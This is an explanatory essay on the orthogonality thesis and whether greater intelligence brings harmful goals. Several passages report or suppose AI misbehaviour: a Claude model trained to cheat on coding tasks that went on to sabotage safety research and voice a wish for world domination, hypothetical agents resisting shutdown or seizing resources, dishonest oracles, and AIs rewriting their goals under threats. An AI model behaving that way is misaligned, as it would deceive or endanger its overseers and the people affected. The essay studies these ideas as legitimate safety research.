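# Does greater intelligence imply harmful goals? The orthogonality thesis and the comparison of humans and AI with a disease

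## What does it mean to ask whether intelligence makes an agent harmful?

Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from doing serious damage, ask whether greater intelligence brings harmful goals. The question applies to any agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, but people mostly ask it about superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills.

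A common intuition is that a very clever machine would turn on us. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey published on 30 September, 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More of them worried about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent). Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. People can have this worry for different reasons. They may think the machine might hate us, have no regard for us, or harm us by mistake.

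The opposite intuition is that such a machine would be too wise to harm anyone. In *aidalahlou's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, aidalahlou asks why people assume that a superintelligence would be evil, when being better than humans at everything "might also include things like goodness and morality". *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and describes superintelligence as "inherently evaluative, inherently wise".

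### Intelligence and goals

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the word "intelligence" to mean different things. In the narrow sense relevant to most of the debate, intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. Bostrom (2012) defines it roughly this way in *The Superintelligent Will*. In this sense, a burglar who plans a theft well is as intelligent as a detective who plans the arrest equally well. Bostrom prefers the narrow sense because it bears most directly on what a system would do. A machine could be very powerful without meeting any philosopher's standard of full rationality or decency.

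*The Superwisdom Thesis* uses a broader definition of intelligence that includes good judgement about what matters. That is a legitimate choice, but it makes a superintelligence wise by definition. A machine that was very good at achieving its goals but lacked this judgement would not count as superintelligent, yet it would be no less dangerous. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) separates intelligence from wisdom, arguing that intelligence takes a goal as given and works towards it. It adds that most working definitions of "artificial general intelligence" describe what a system can do and don't specify which goals it pursues.

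A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. People who put on a favourite record usually want to hear the music for its own sake, so hearing it is a final goal. Filing a tax return, an example of Bostrom's, is an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but most people do because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

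Conduct does not always show which kind of goal is behind it. An employee who cares about customers and one who cares only about promotion may treat customers identically for years, then act differently when a promotion depends on cheating a customer. Nobody can determine a machine's final goals from a period of good behaviour either.

### Malice, indifference and mistake

Suppose a builder lays the foundations of a house on an ants' nest and the ants die. This could happen in at least three ways.

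A builder might destroy an ants' nest out of malice, out of indifference or by mistake. Malice is wanting others to come to harm for its own sake, as when the builder hates ants and picks the plot because the nest is there. Indifference is giving no weight to whether others come to harm, as when the builder knows about the nest and has nothing against ants, but puts the house wherever it is cheapest. The harm is a mistake if the builder doesn't know the ants are there and would gladly have moved the foundations a few metres to spare them.

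The ants fare the same in all three cases, but protecting them would require something different in each. Telling the ignorant builder about the nest is enough. Telling the indifferent builder wouldn't help, but offering an equally good plot next door or imposing a fine for killing ants might. The builder who hates ants would pay extra to destroy the nest even if it were across the road.

The example adapts one from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who took questions on Reddit in October 2015. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015), a digest of the session, summarizes one question as whether AI is evil. Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He added that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project could flood an anthill without being an "evil ant-hater".

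Agents can also cause harm by mistake. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) attribute most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge, or too little wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. Better prediction should make mistakes from ignorance rarer, at least on any given task. It should not do the same for harm from malice or indifference, because it makes the agent better at getting what it wants. A harmful goal is therefore one that would hurt people if pursued competently, whether the harm is intended or a side effect.

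### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about clever machines often slide between four claims, which need separate names:

1. The malice claim: intelligence entails malice, so that any sufficiently intelligent agent will want others to come to harm.
2. The goodness claim: intelligence entails goodness, so that any sufficiently intelligent agent will want what is right.
3. The compatibility claim: intelligence can go with either, because skill at reaching ends does not fix the ends.
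4. The forecast: AI, as companies actually build it, is likely to have harmful goals.

In the best-known version of the compatibility claim, the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom argues that agents at almost every level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.

Claims about what intelligence entails are easy to refute in principle, since one counterexample is enough. A single possible agent that is highly intelligent and wishes nobody ill would refute the malice claim. It would not refute the forecast, for two reasons. First, the forecast is about likelihood, and things can be likely without being necessary. Frying chips does not entail a kitchen fire, for example, but it still causes some. Second, the forecast is about harmful goals in general, and the builder who ignores ants has a goal that harms them without malice. So the common reassurance that a machine would have no reason to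 hate us may well be true, but it does not answer Hawking's worry.

People also make the reverse error of treating the compatibility claim as proof of the forecast. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a human-respecting goal would be easy in practice. Nor does it imply that this would be hard, since it allows for both a kind superintelligence and a murderous one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents the thesis as the absence of a guarantee that a very capable system will care about human welfare or the moral good, or dislike power. That is a reason against extreme confidence before anyone switches the system on, but it is not enough to establish a probability of disaster.

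The extra premises are mostly about training. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the case for catastrophe in order to criticise it. Its premises are that nobody knows how to give a powerful AI system a specific goal, that there are theoretical reasons to expect systems made by machine learning to generally end up with goals other than the ones they were trained towards, and that goals that go astray at random are probably bad enough to cause extinction. Each of these could be false even if the compatibility claim is true.

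People who accept the compatibility claim therefore disagree widely about the forecast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, makes the strongest forecast. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) holds that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build one with anything like current methods. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, accepts a significant chance of extinction but not near-certainty, partly because people might design a superintelligence to be humble and cautious.

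*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the forecast on empirical grounds. It addresses goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that worked well enough in training and then pursues the wrong thing in new surroundings. A standard example is a simple agent that collects keys and ignores the chests they open. The paper argues that no known case comes close to the scale of error a catastrophe would require, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. The argument about scale has force, but the one about explanation is weaker, because the dispute is about whether a system that can explain the mistake also has the right goal.

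The links that do hold between the claims run in the other direction. If the malice claim were true, the forecast would follow for any AI that was intelligent enough, and the goodness claim would make it false for the same machines. The compatibility claim matters because it rules out both of these claims, so neither can settle the forecast, but it has critics of its own. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the usual stories of a superintelligence with a trivial goal highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values. It argues that the two evolved together in living things, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This concerns how minds come about, and it would take a further argument to show that the values that come with intelligence are good for anyone else.

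A popular argument is that humans spread over the planet as a virus spreads through a host, so a more intelligent AI would do the same, or would treat humans as the disease. This argument relies on a single case, because humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) is more careful but also relies on a single case. It doubts that general intelligence is good even for the species that has it, and concludes that the value of such intelligence is an "open empirical question".

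### How present AI systems get their dispositions

The forecast depends on how companies build AI. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence's designers would specify its original motivations. The developers of today's large language models, the systems behind AI assistants, instead train a network of adjustable numbers called weights. The training produces the system's dispositions, and the developers do not write a final goal into the program.

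A language model's training begins with pretraining on a vast body of text. According to the University of Texas at Austin's slides *How models are made*, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A calculation then measures how wrong the prediction was and how much each weight contributed to the error, and every weight is adjusted slightly to reduce it. This happens trillions of times. Predicting human writing well requires predicting people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a man called David must decide whether to recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use the word "personas" for the characters a model learns to simulate in this way.

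A pretrained model continues text, whether or not the result is helpful. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* describes two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts text but learns from examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgements of the model's answers are used to reward it, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers also reward success at tasks such as writing code.

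Some developers add written principles. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, an announcement from January 2026, explains that Claude uses the constitution to generate training material for later versions: documents about the principles, conversations in which they matter, answers that fit them, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic has found that training a model on documents about the constitution and invented stories of AIs behaving admirably improved its conduct in tests, and that the gain lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* stresses that a constitution is an input to training, not a description of the resulting behaviour. Askell and colleagues concede that any given version of Claude could have harmful values.

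A model can also learn more from training than its designers intended. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory in Marks and colleagues, reports that when researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, it also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. The proposed explanation is that the training changed the character the model was playing, because someone who cheats at coding may well be malicious in other ways. The wider change did not appear when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, since cheating on request is not a sign of bad character.

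If that theory is right, present systems fit poorly with Bostrom's 2012 expectation that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Anthropic now describes human-like behaviour as the default and says it would not know how to train an assistant without it. Human-like behaviour is not necessarily good, since models also learn from the many liars and tyrants in human writing. It is also unclear how much the theory explains. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to speak of the assistant character's goals, but much less safe to speak of the goals of the network that produces it. Anthropic leaves open whether post-training also gives the network goals of its own, and whether assistants will remain as human-like if post-training keeps growing, as it did substantially during 2025.

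## What does the orthogonality thesis say, and what supports it?

The standard version of the compatibility claim dates from 2012, when Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", meaning axes at right angles, like those of a graph. He claims that, in principle, an agent at more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. One very intelligent agent could want to cure every disease, and another, equally intelligent, could want to calculate the decimals of pi forever. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* traces the stock example, an AI that wants nothing except as many paperclips as possible, to Bostrom's 2003 paper.

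### What the qualifications leave out

The words "in principle" limit the thesis to logical possibility. The thesis would still be true if nearly all intelligent agents were kind, or if nearly all were cruel, as long as exceptions could exist. The words "more or less" allow for some combinations of intelligence and goals that are impossible. For example, a very simple mind can't hold a very complex goal, because storing the goal takes memory and using it to make decisions takes processing power. Storing a moral treatise on a thermostat's memory chip would not give the thermostat moral goals, because the text would not affect what the thermostat does.

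Bostrom's other exception concerns minds that can modify themselves. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid could exist, but it might not stay intelligent for long.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but begins by conceding that, "taken literally", it is false. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, either directly ("I want to be much less efficient!") or indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Other goals are too unwieldy for any agent to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check each time. Armstrong therefore argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is feasibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.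 He restricts the claim to high intelligence because it is always possible to make an agent less capable.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, looks for further problems with self-referential goals in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). But these exclusions do little to ease worries about harm, because they rule out neither "kill everyone" nor "harm no one". Both are short goals that don't mention the agent's intelligence.

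### Hume, and how to do without him

The oldest support for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online article that sets out the views of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, cites Hume's most extreme example, that reason does not forbid a person to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

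If Hume's theory is right, an agent could believe, for example, that cruelty is wrong without being motivated by that belief. The theory therefore blocks an obvious objection to the thesis, which is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold such beliefs and gain new motives from them.

Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, so Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

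- An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. A gambler can sincerely believe that he ought to go home, feel some pull towards the door, and stay at the table.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. An agent could be superb at prediction and planning without ever forming a view about right and wrong.
- Someone might be able to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire. A theory of how beliefs move people would then not apply to it.

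The first way is the most secure, because human life is full of examples. The second is harder to defend for an agent that has to deal with people, since predicting what people will do involves knowing what they think is right. But an agent can know that a neighbour thinks eating pork is wrong without thinking so itself. Whether there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them is a separate dispute. Bostrom argues that the thesis can hold even if there are, as long as an agent can plan well without the faculty for understanding them.

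That reply depends on separating intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense, which Bostrom does with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest twinge on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

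Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man could still be intelligent. He might research dentists thoroughly, find the one practice that does root canals without anaesthetic at half the price, and book an appointment for a Tuesday. This is excellent planning given what he wants at the time. If he wanted the least pain over his whole life, the same booking would be a mistake. Whether a plan is clever depends on the goal it serves, so an odd goal is not in itself evidence of poor planning.

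### One search, opposite goals

A simple planner shows how a machine's intelligence could be separate from its goal. Suppose a city uses a program to decide how to use its flu vaccine. The program lists the plans, predicts how many people will die of flu under each, turns the prediction into a score, and chooses the plan with the highest score. If its goal is to save lives, the score is the predicted number of deaths with a minus sign in front, and deleting the minus sign would give it the opposite goal.

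| Plan | Predicted deaths | Score if the goal is few deaths | Score if the goal is many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate care homes first | 20 | −20 | 20 |
| Vaccinate whoever turns up | 60 | −60 | 60 |
| Leave the vaccine in the warehouse | 100 | −100 | 100 |

With the minus sign, the program sends the vaccine to the care homes, but without the sign it leaves the vaccine in the warehouse. In symbols, the first program chooses the plan *a* that maximises *U*(*a*), and the second chooses the plan that maximises −*U*(*a*). Both use the same list of plans, the same forecasts and the same rule for choosing. All the expertise is in the forecasts, and a better forecast would help the first program save more people and the second kill more.

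A program whose only goal was to minimize spending would also leave the vaccine in the warehouse if that were the cheapest plan. As many people would die as under the malicious program, even though this one was merely indifferent to them.

The vaccine program is simpler than most real systems because its goal is a separate part that someone can swap. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a blog post on machine learning, distinguishes two kinds of orthogonality. Orthogonality in design means that people could build a system for any goal, and orthogonality at runtime means that a finished system could switch between goals. The vaccine program has both, but many trained systems have only the first. Planning every step from scratch takes a lot of computation, so developers often train a network to go straight from a situation to an action that has earned reward in the past. Such a network may be useless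 if the reward changes, because it has learned only what mattered for the old one.

To reverse the goal of a system like that, someone would have to train it with the reward reversed. OpenAI once did this by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler and colleagues, describes an early attempt to train language models on human judgements. In one task, people rated the model's continuations of a text, and the training was supposed to reward continuations with positive sentiment. While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward.

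This would normally have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying too far from natural language, and together the two reversals kept the model fluent while it optimised for negative sentiment. The researchers had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. Each low rating, meant as a correction, encouraged more of the same. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have let a rater halt the training.

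The accident is good evidence that the same training method, with the same people giving the same kind of ratings, can produce either fluent text that people like or fluent text that they find as bad as possible, depending on a sign in the code. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the 2019 model was not planning anything and a far more capable system might differ in ways that matter.

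### Yudkowsky's unpaid paperclip maker

Yudkowsky extends the point to very capable agents by starting with people. On Arbital, he imagines aliens credibly offering humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would build factories, research better alloys and argue about logistics, while still growing food. To do this, they would have to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and which policy would produce a very large number, and neither question is especially mysterious.

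An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same two questions, so it could do the work with no skills beyond those of the paid workers. The argument applies only to goals that someone could achieve for pay. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, even if they were paid to, so an agent with that goal would fail too.

Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that at least one possible agent design pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, because pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder than working out how to achieve it. According to Arbital, the strong form would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because some defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are, while workers paid to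 make paperclips, who know why they want the money, lacked that defect and could be far more intelligent.

Yudkowsky answers that the agent has no opinion about what matters, so it has no mistaken belief, such as that paperclips matter more than people, for greater intelligence to correct. It works out which action leads to more paperclips, which is a question of fact, and then takes that action. This answer is persuasive if the agent resembles the vaccine program, which keeps its forecasts separate from its score. It is less persuasive if intelligence in practice requires an agent to examine its own goals in a way that changes them, and the payment story doesn't show whether it does.

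Arbital accepts that the sheer number of possible minds is weak support for the thesis, because a sceptic might object that the argument proves too much. Some possible minds presumably believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and nobody concludes that such a mind could be superintelligent. But a false belief about arithmetic would interfere with a mind's plans in a way that wanting paperclips would not. A mind that gets its sums wrong will order too little steel, for example, and its factories will stand idle.

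In the comments on Arbital's article, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objects to Yudkowsky's near-certainty. He agrees that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, but points out that this doesn't show they could all be equally efficient. An agent with a complex goal must use some of its memory and communication for that goal. It may also have to keep suppressing internal processes that multiply for their own sake, which an agent that only wanted to spread its influence might not need to do. Christiano expects any loss of efficiency to be small, "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

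Christiano also thinks that if some goals turn out to be incompatible with the highest efficiency, human values are much more likely to be among them than making paperclips. In his view, the more plausible ways for the orthogonality thesis to be false would make a kind superintelligence harder to build, although people often hope the thesis is false because they think that would make superintelligence safe.

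### Armstrong's route from ideal agents to real ones

The arguments so far show that a brilliant agent with a trivial or terrible goal is not a contradiction. Armstrong argues in three steps that people could build one.

Armstrong begins with ideal agents. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal its designer chooses, and no agent does this better by more than a fixed amount. No computer could run it. He then imagines giving such an agent a goal G and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue G. If it succeeded, a real agent with goal G would be possible.

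According to Armstrong, a critic of the orthogonality thesis must accept that, for some goal G, even a designer with unlimited intelligence and time would fail to build a capable agent with that goal. A human society that devoted a million years to the project would also fail, and no training or evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent. Because Armstrong counts an organised society as an agent, the critic must also accept that the society could not achieve G itself, however much it wanted to. He finds this last consequence especially hard to believe, given what people can do when they are sufficiently motivated.

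The second step concerns AI about as capable as a human. Human goals vary enormously, and Armstrong argues that an AI could have any goal a person has ever had. In the simplest case, the AI would be a digital copy of that person's brain. To extend the argument beyond human goals, he uses the fact that people will do almost anything with a gun to their head. A programmer could build a similar threat into a machine with two parts. One part would be a capable worker that cares above all about its own survival, and the other a simple overseer that measures progress towards some goal G and erases the worker if there is none. The worker pursues G only as an instrumental goal, but the machine as a whole behaves like an agent whose final goal is G.

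Armstrong considers the third step, to superhuman AI, the most vulnerable. For it to fail, any process that makes a machine superintelligent would have to push it towards the same few goals, even if a designer who wanted G knew about the push and did everything possible to prevent it. Armstrong suspects that this idea appeals to people because of how it is worded. The claim that all rational beings would adopt the same morality sounds plausible, but it sounds absurd when reworded to say that all extremely efficient algorithms would end up performing the same task. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

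His best argument at this stage involves an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects an oracle to an AI that has human-level ability and goal G. Before each decision, the AI asks the oracle what would happen under each option and picks the one that serves G best. Together they form a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that a superintelligence could have goal G must therefore deny that oracles are possible, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

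In practice, an oracle with goals of its own might answer dishonestly, and building an honest one could be very difficult. That is a serious problem for engineers, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence with goal G is impossible. Armstrong thinks his argument as a whole makes the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but doesn't prove it. He falls back on the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. For AI designers, he writes, this is mainly a warning that they cannot count on intelligence to supply good goals and must work on the goals directly.

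### Goals that change as the agent learns

In all these arguments, a goal stays fixed while the agent gets cleverer. Jessica Taylor disputes this in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. An agent has to state its goal in terms of the things it believes exist, and learning changes those beliefs. A man whose deepest wish is to please the spirit of the river can't simply keep that goal if he learns enough to stop believing in the spirit. He might start caring about the river, or about his neighbours who still worship it, or about neither. Even "paperclip" is a rough everyday category, and an agent that thought in terms of fundamental physics would have to decide what counted as one.

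Taylor calls the relation between intelligence and goals oblique, because the two are related but more intelligent agents need not converge on the same goals. This is a good objection to Arbital's strong form, since it suggests that some goals fit some levels of intelligence more naturally than others. It is less effective against the weak form, which Taylor doubts but does not claim to have refuted. It also doesn't support the view that intelligence brings goodness, since learning physics might force an agent to reinterpret its goal without making the new version any kinder.

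*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong essay from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is logically possible but argues that such a goal is unlikely to survive training, competition and self-improvement. It predicts that the systems that do survive would increasingly value intelligence itself. These claims are about which goals are likely, so they don't contradict Bostrom's thesis about which goals are possible.

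### Agents with a reason to change their own goals

An agent usually has a strong reason to keep its goals. In an example from Arbital, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want murders and can foresee that taking the pill would lead to them. A paperclip maker would likewise refuse a pill that made it care about human welfare, because taking it would lead to fewer paperclips.

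Bostrom mentions exceptions, including an agent that wants to become compassionate and one that drops part of a goal because storing it takes more resources than it is worth. He also notes that an agent may gain by changing its goals when others can see them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this last case in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and a utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it.

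*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, a preprint, works through several examples. In one, an AI promises to reward a woman, Alice, if she treats it well. Once she has done so, rewarding her would gain the AI nothing, so she doesn't believe the promise and treats the AI badly. But if the AI can change itself so that it would hate to break its word, and Alice can see the change, she will trust it, and the AI will do better even by the standard of its old goal. Just resolving to keep the promise would not have worked, because Alice responds to what she can see of the AI's goals.

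In another example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one agent visibly changes its preferences so that it would rather get nothing than less than $80, it will probably get $80, because the other prefers $20 to nothing. If both agents make this change, they both get nothing.

A series of such changes can take an agent far from its original goal. For example, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and both adopt the goal of making paperclips and thumbtacks in equal measure to earn each other's trust. They then meet a powerful third AI that wants thumbtacks and no paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their joint goal, the extra thumbtacks from cooperation outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maker now wants a universe without paperclips, although each change was rational under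 the goal it had at the time.

Miller and colleagues offer these cases as counterexamples only to a strong version of the thesis, and they use "strong" differently from Arbital. Their strong thesis is that more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, and their weak thesis is that each pairing is possible in at least one environment. The cases count against the strong thesis because a more intelligent agent is better at seeing when changing its goal would benefit it, so its eventual goals depend partly on its intelligence.

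How much an AI's goals change depends on how many rivals it has and how powerful they are. Where many equally advanced AIs compete for barely enough resources, each may have to give up nearly all of its original goal to influence the others, and the survivors could end up wanting almost the same thing. With only a few powerful rivals, an AI would probably make smaller changes. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need anyone's trust and can keep its original goal. If a single superintelligence outgrew all its rivals, humans would be dealing with this last kind of AI. Miller and colleagues state that their analysis does not weaken the arguments about the risks of AGI.

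## Would a more intelligent agent recognise what is right and act on it?

The agents in Miller and colleagues' examples change their goals to gain an advantage, but people sometimes change theirs because they come to think the old ones were wrong. If a superintelligence did this too, and better than people do, a bad goal might not last long. The best arguments that intelligence leads to goodness start from this possibility.

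### Stepping back from a goal

According to Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escapes human control would need general intelligence, which is the whole range of human mental abilities or more. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the narrow sense that Bostrom uses. Their objection runs roughly as follows:

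1. An AI could escape human control only if it had general intelligence.
2. An agent with general intelligence can reflect on its goals and revise them, as humans do.
3. An agent that can do this would not keep just any goal.
4. So the orthogonality thesis does not hold for the AI that people fear.

Müller and Cannon support the first premise by pointing out that AlphaZero, which plays board games better than any human, is no threat to anyone because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to consider the situation outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it would play better with more computers. An adult playing chess with a small child also considers the situation outside the game, and may let the child win because the point is for both of them to enjoy it. They ask why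 a machine that could reason about being switched off could not also reason about the point of playing.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a machine expect it to work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to question that goal, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence could not do the same.

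Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies by going through four possibilities that Müller and Cannon raise:

- **The agent cannot reflect on its goals.** Häggström rules this out, because a superintelligence can by definition do any kind of thinking that humans can.
- **It can reflect but doesn't.** It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, since choosing those well is a large part of intelligence. How often it would question its final goal is unclear and may depend on its design.
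- **It reflects but doesn't revise.** Häggström expects this in nearly all cases.
- **It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones.** He rules this out too, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

The argument therefore depends on why an agent would reflect on its goal and then keep it. Suppose an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It has not changed its goal yet, so it can only judge "better" by the number of paperclips. Switching would result in fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal, however much it knows about ecosystems. It would refuse a pill that made it care about human welfare for the same reason.

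The exceptions that Häggström allows are bargains and threats like those in Miller and colleagues' examples, and they don't involve moral insight.

Häggström agrees that the machine in the Go example could consider whether killing all humans would be bad, but argues that a more intelligent mind is also better at rejecting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the machine would be right to conclude that killing everyone is not bad in itself. If "bad" means "causing more suffering than pleasure", it could agree that the killing would be bad and still not care. Müller and Cannon's argument requires a sense of "bad" that the machine would both recognise and care about.

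### Does the reply assume a fixed goal?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maker couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do, rather than just making paperclips. This reply works best for an agent whose goal is explicit and fixed, like the vaccine program in the previous section. Häggström later conceded that the reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of the kind in dispute.

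The assumption that what an agent knows is independent of what it values comes from classical decision theory. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* notes that the theory treats the two as independent variables from the outset. A result derived from that theory therefore can't show that they are independent in real minds.

Even when an agent has an explicit goal, it is disputed whether rationality requires the agent to keep it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that it does not. In one of their examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops this goal on Monday night and refuses a slice on Tuesday. She never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time, so they conclude that she has not been irrational.

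A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she gives up a necessary step towards a blue wall while she still wants one, which seems irrational whatever she wants the next day.

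The two sides have different kinds of agent in mind. An agent might judge the whole future by its present values, choosing the action that maximises

E[Σ<sub>t</sub> V<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>)],

where s<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at time t, V<sub>0</sub> is the agent's present way of scoring states, and E is the expected value. This agent presses Marian's button. Another agent might judge each moment by the values it will have at that moment, which means replacing V<sub>0</sub> with V<sub>t</sub>. As a participant in the discussion points out, that agent would want to change itself at once so that its goals were very easy to achieve. Such an agent would be of little use to anyone, so developers have a reason to prefer the kind that protects its goals.

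One of the paper's authors agrees in the discussion that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. In any case, if an agent can rationally drop its goals, it can drop good ones as well as bad ones. Ronya could just as rationally have dropped a goal of giving cake to the hungry.

### Goals that an agent still has to work out

Most goals are much less precise than a number to maximise. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, builds an argument on this, using several ideas that Bostrom himself accepts:

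1. Any goal of real complexity is too vague for programmers to specify in full, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its goal is.
2. An agent learns a final goal by making its goals and beliefs cohere, or fit together.
3. They must also fit the goals of its later versions and copies, and those of the designers who gave it its purpose.
4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's, so the agent would look for coherence among the goals of all.
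5. Forming one's own goals in this way is ethical reasoning, or very close to it.

Petersen, like Taylor, notes that "paperclip" is a rough category. It is unclear whether it includes staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at once. Perhaps something is a paperclip only if it has a fair chance of holding paper. If so, a machine that turned all the paper and all the people into "paperclips" would have failed at its own goal.

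It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal, because judging one goal better than another requires a standard, and that standard then looks like the agent's real final goal. Petersen answers that coherence can guide an agent without being a goal itself. His example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*, who comes to value warm cheer over money. Even if we say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it involves is much the same as working out what he ultimately wants.

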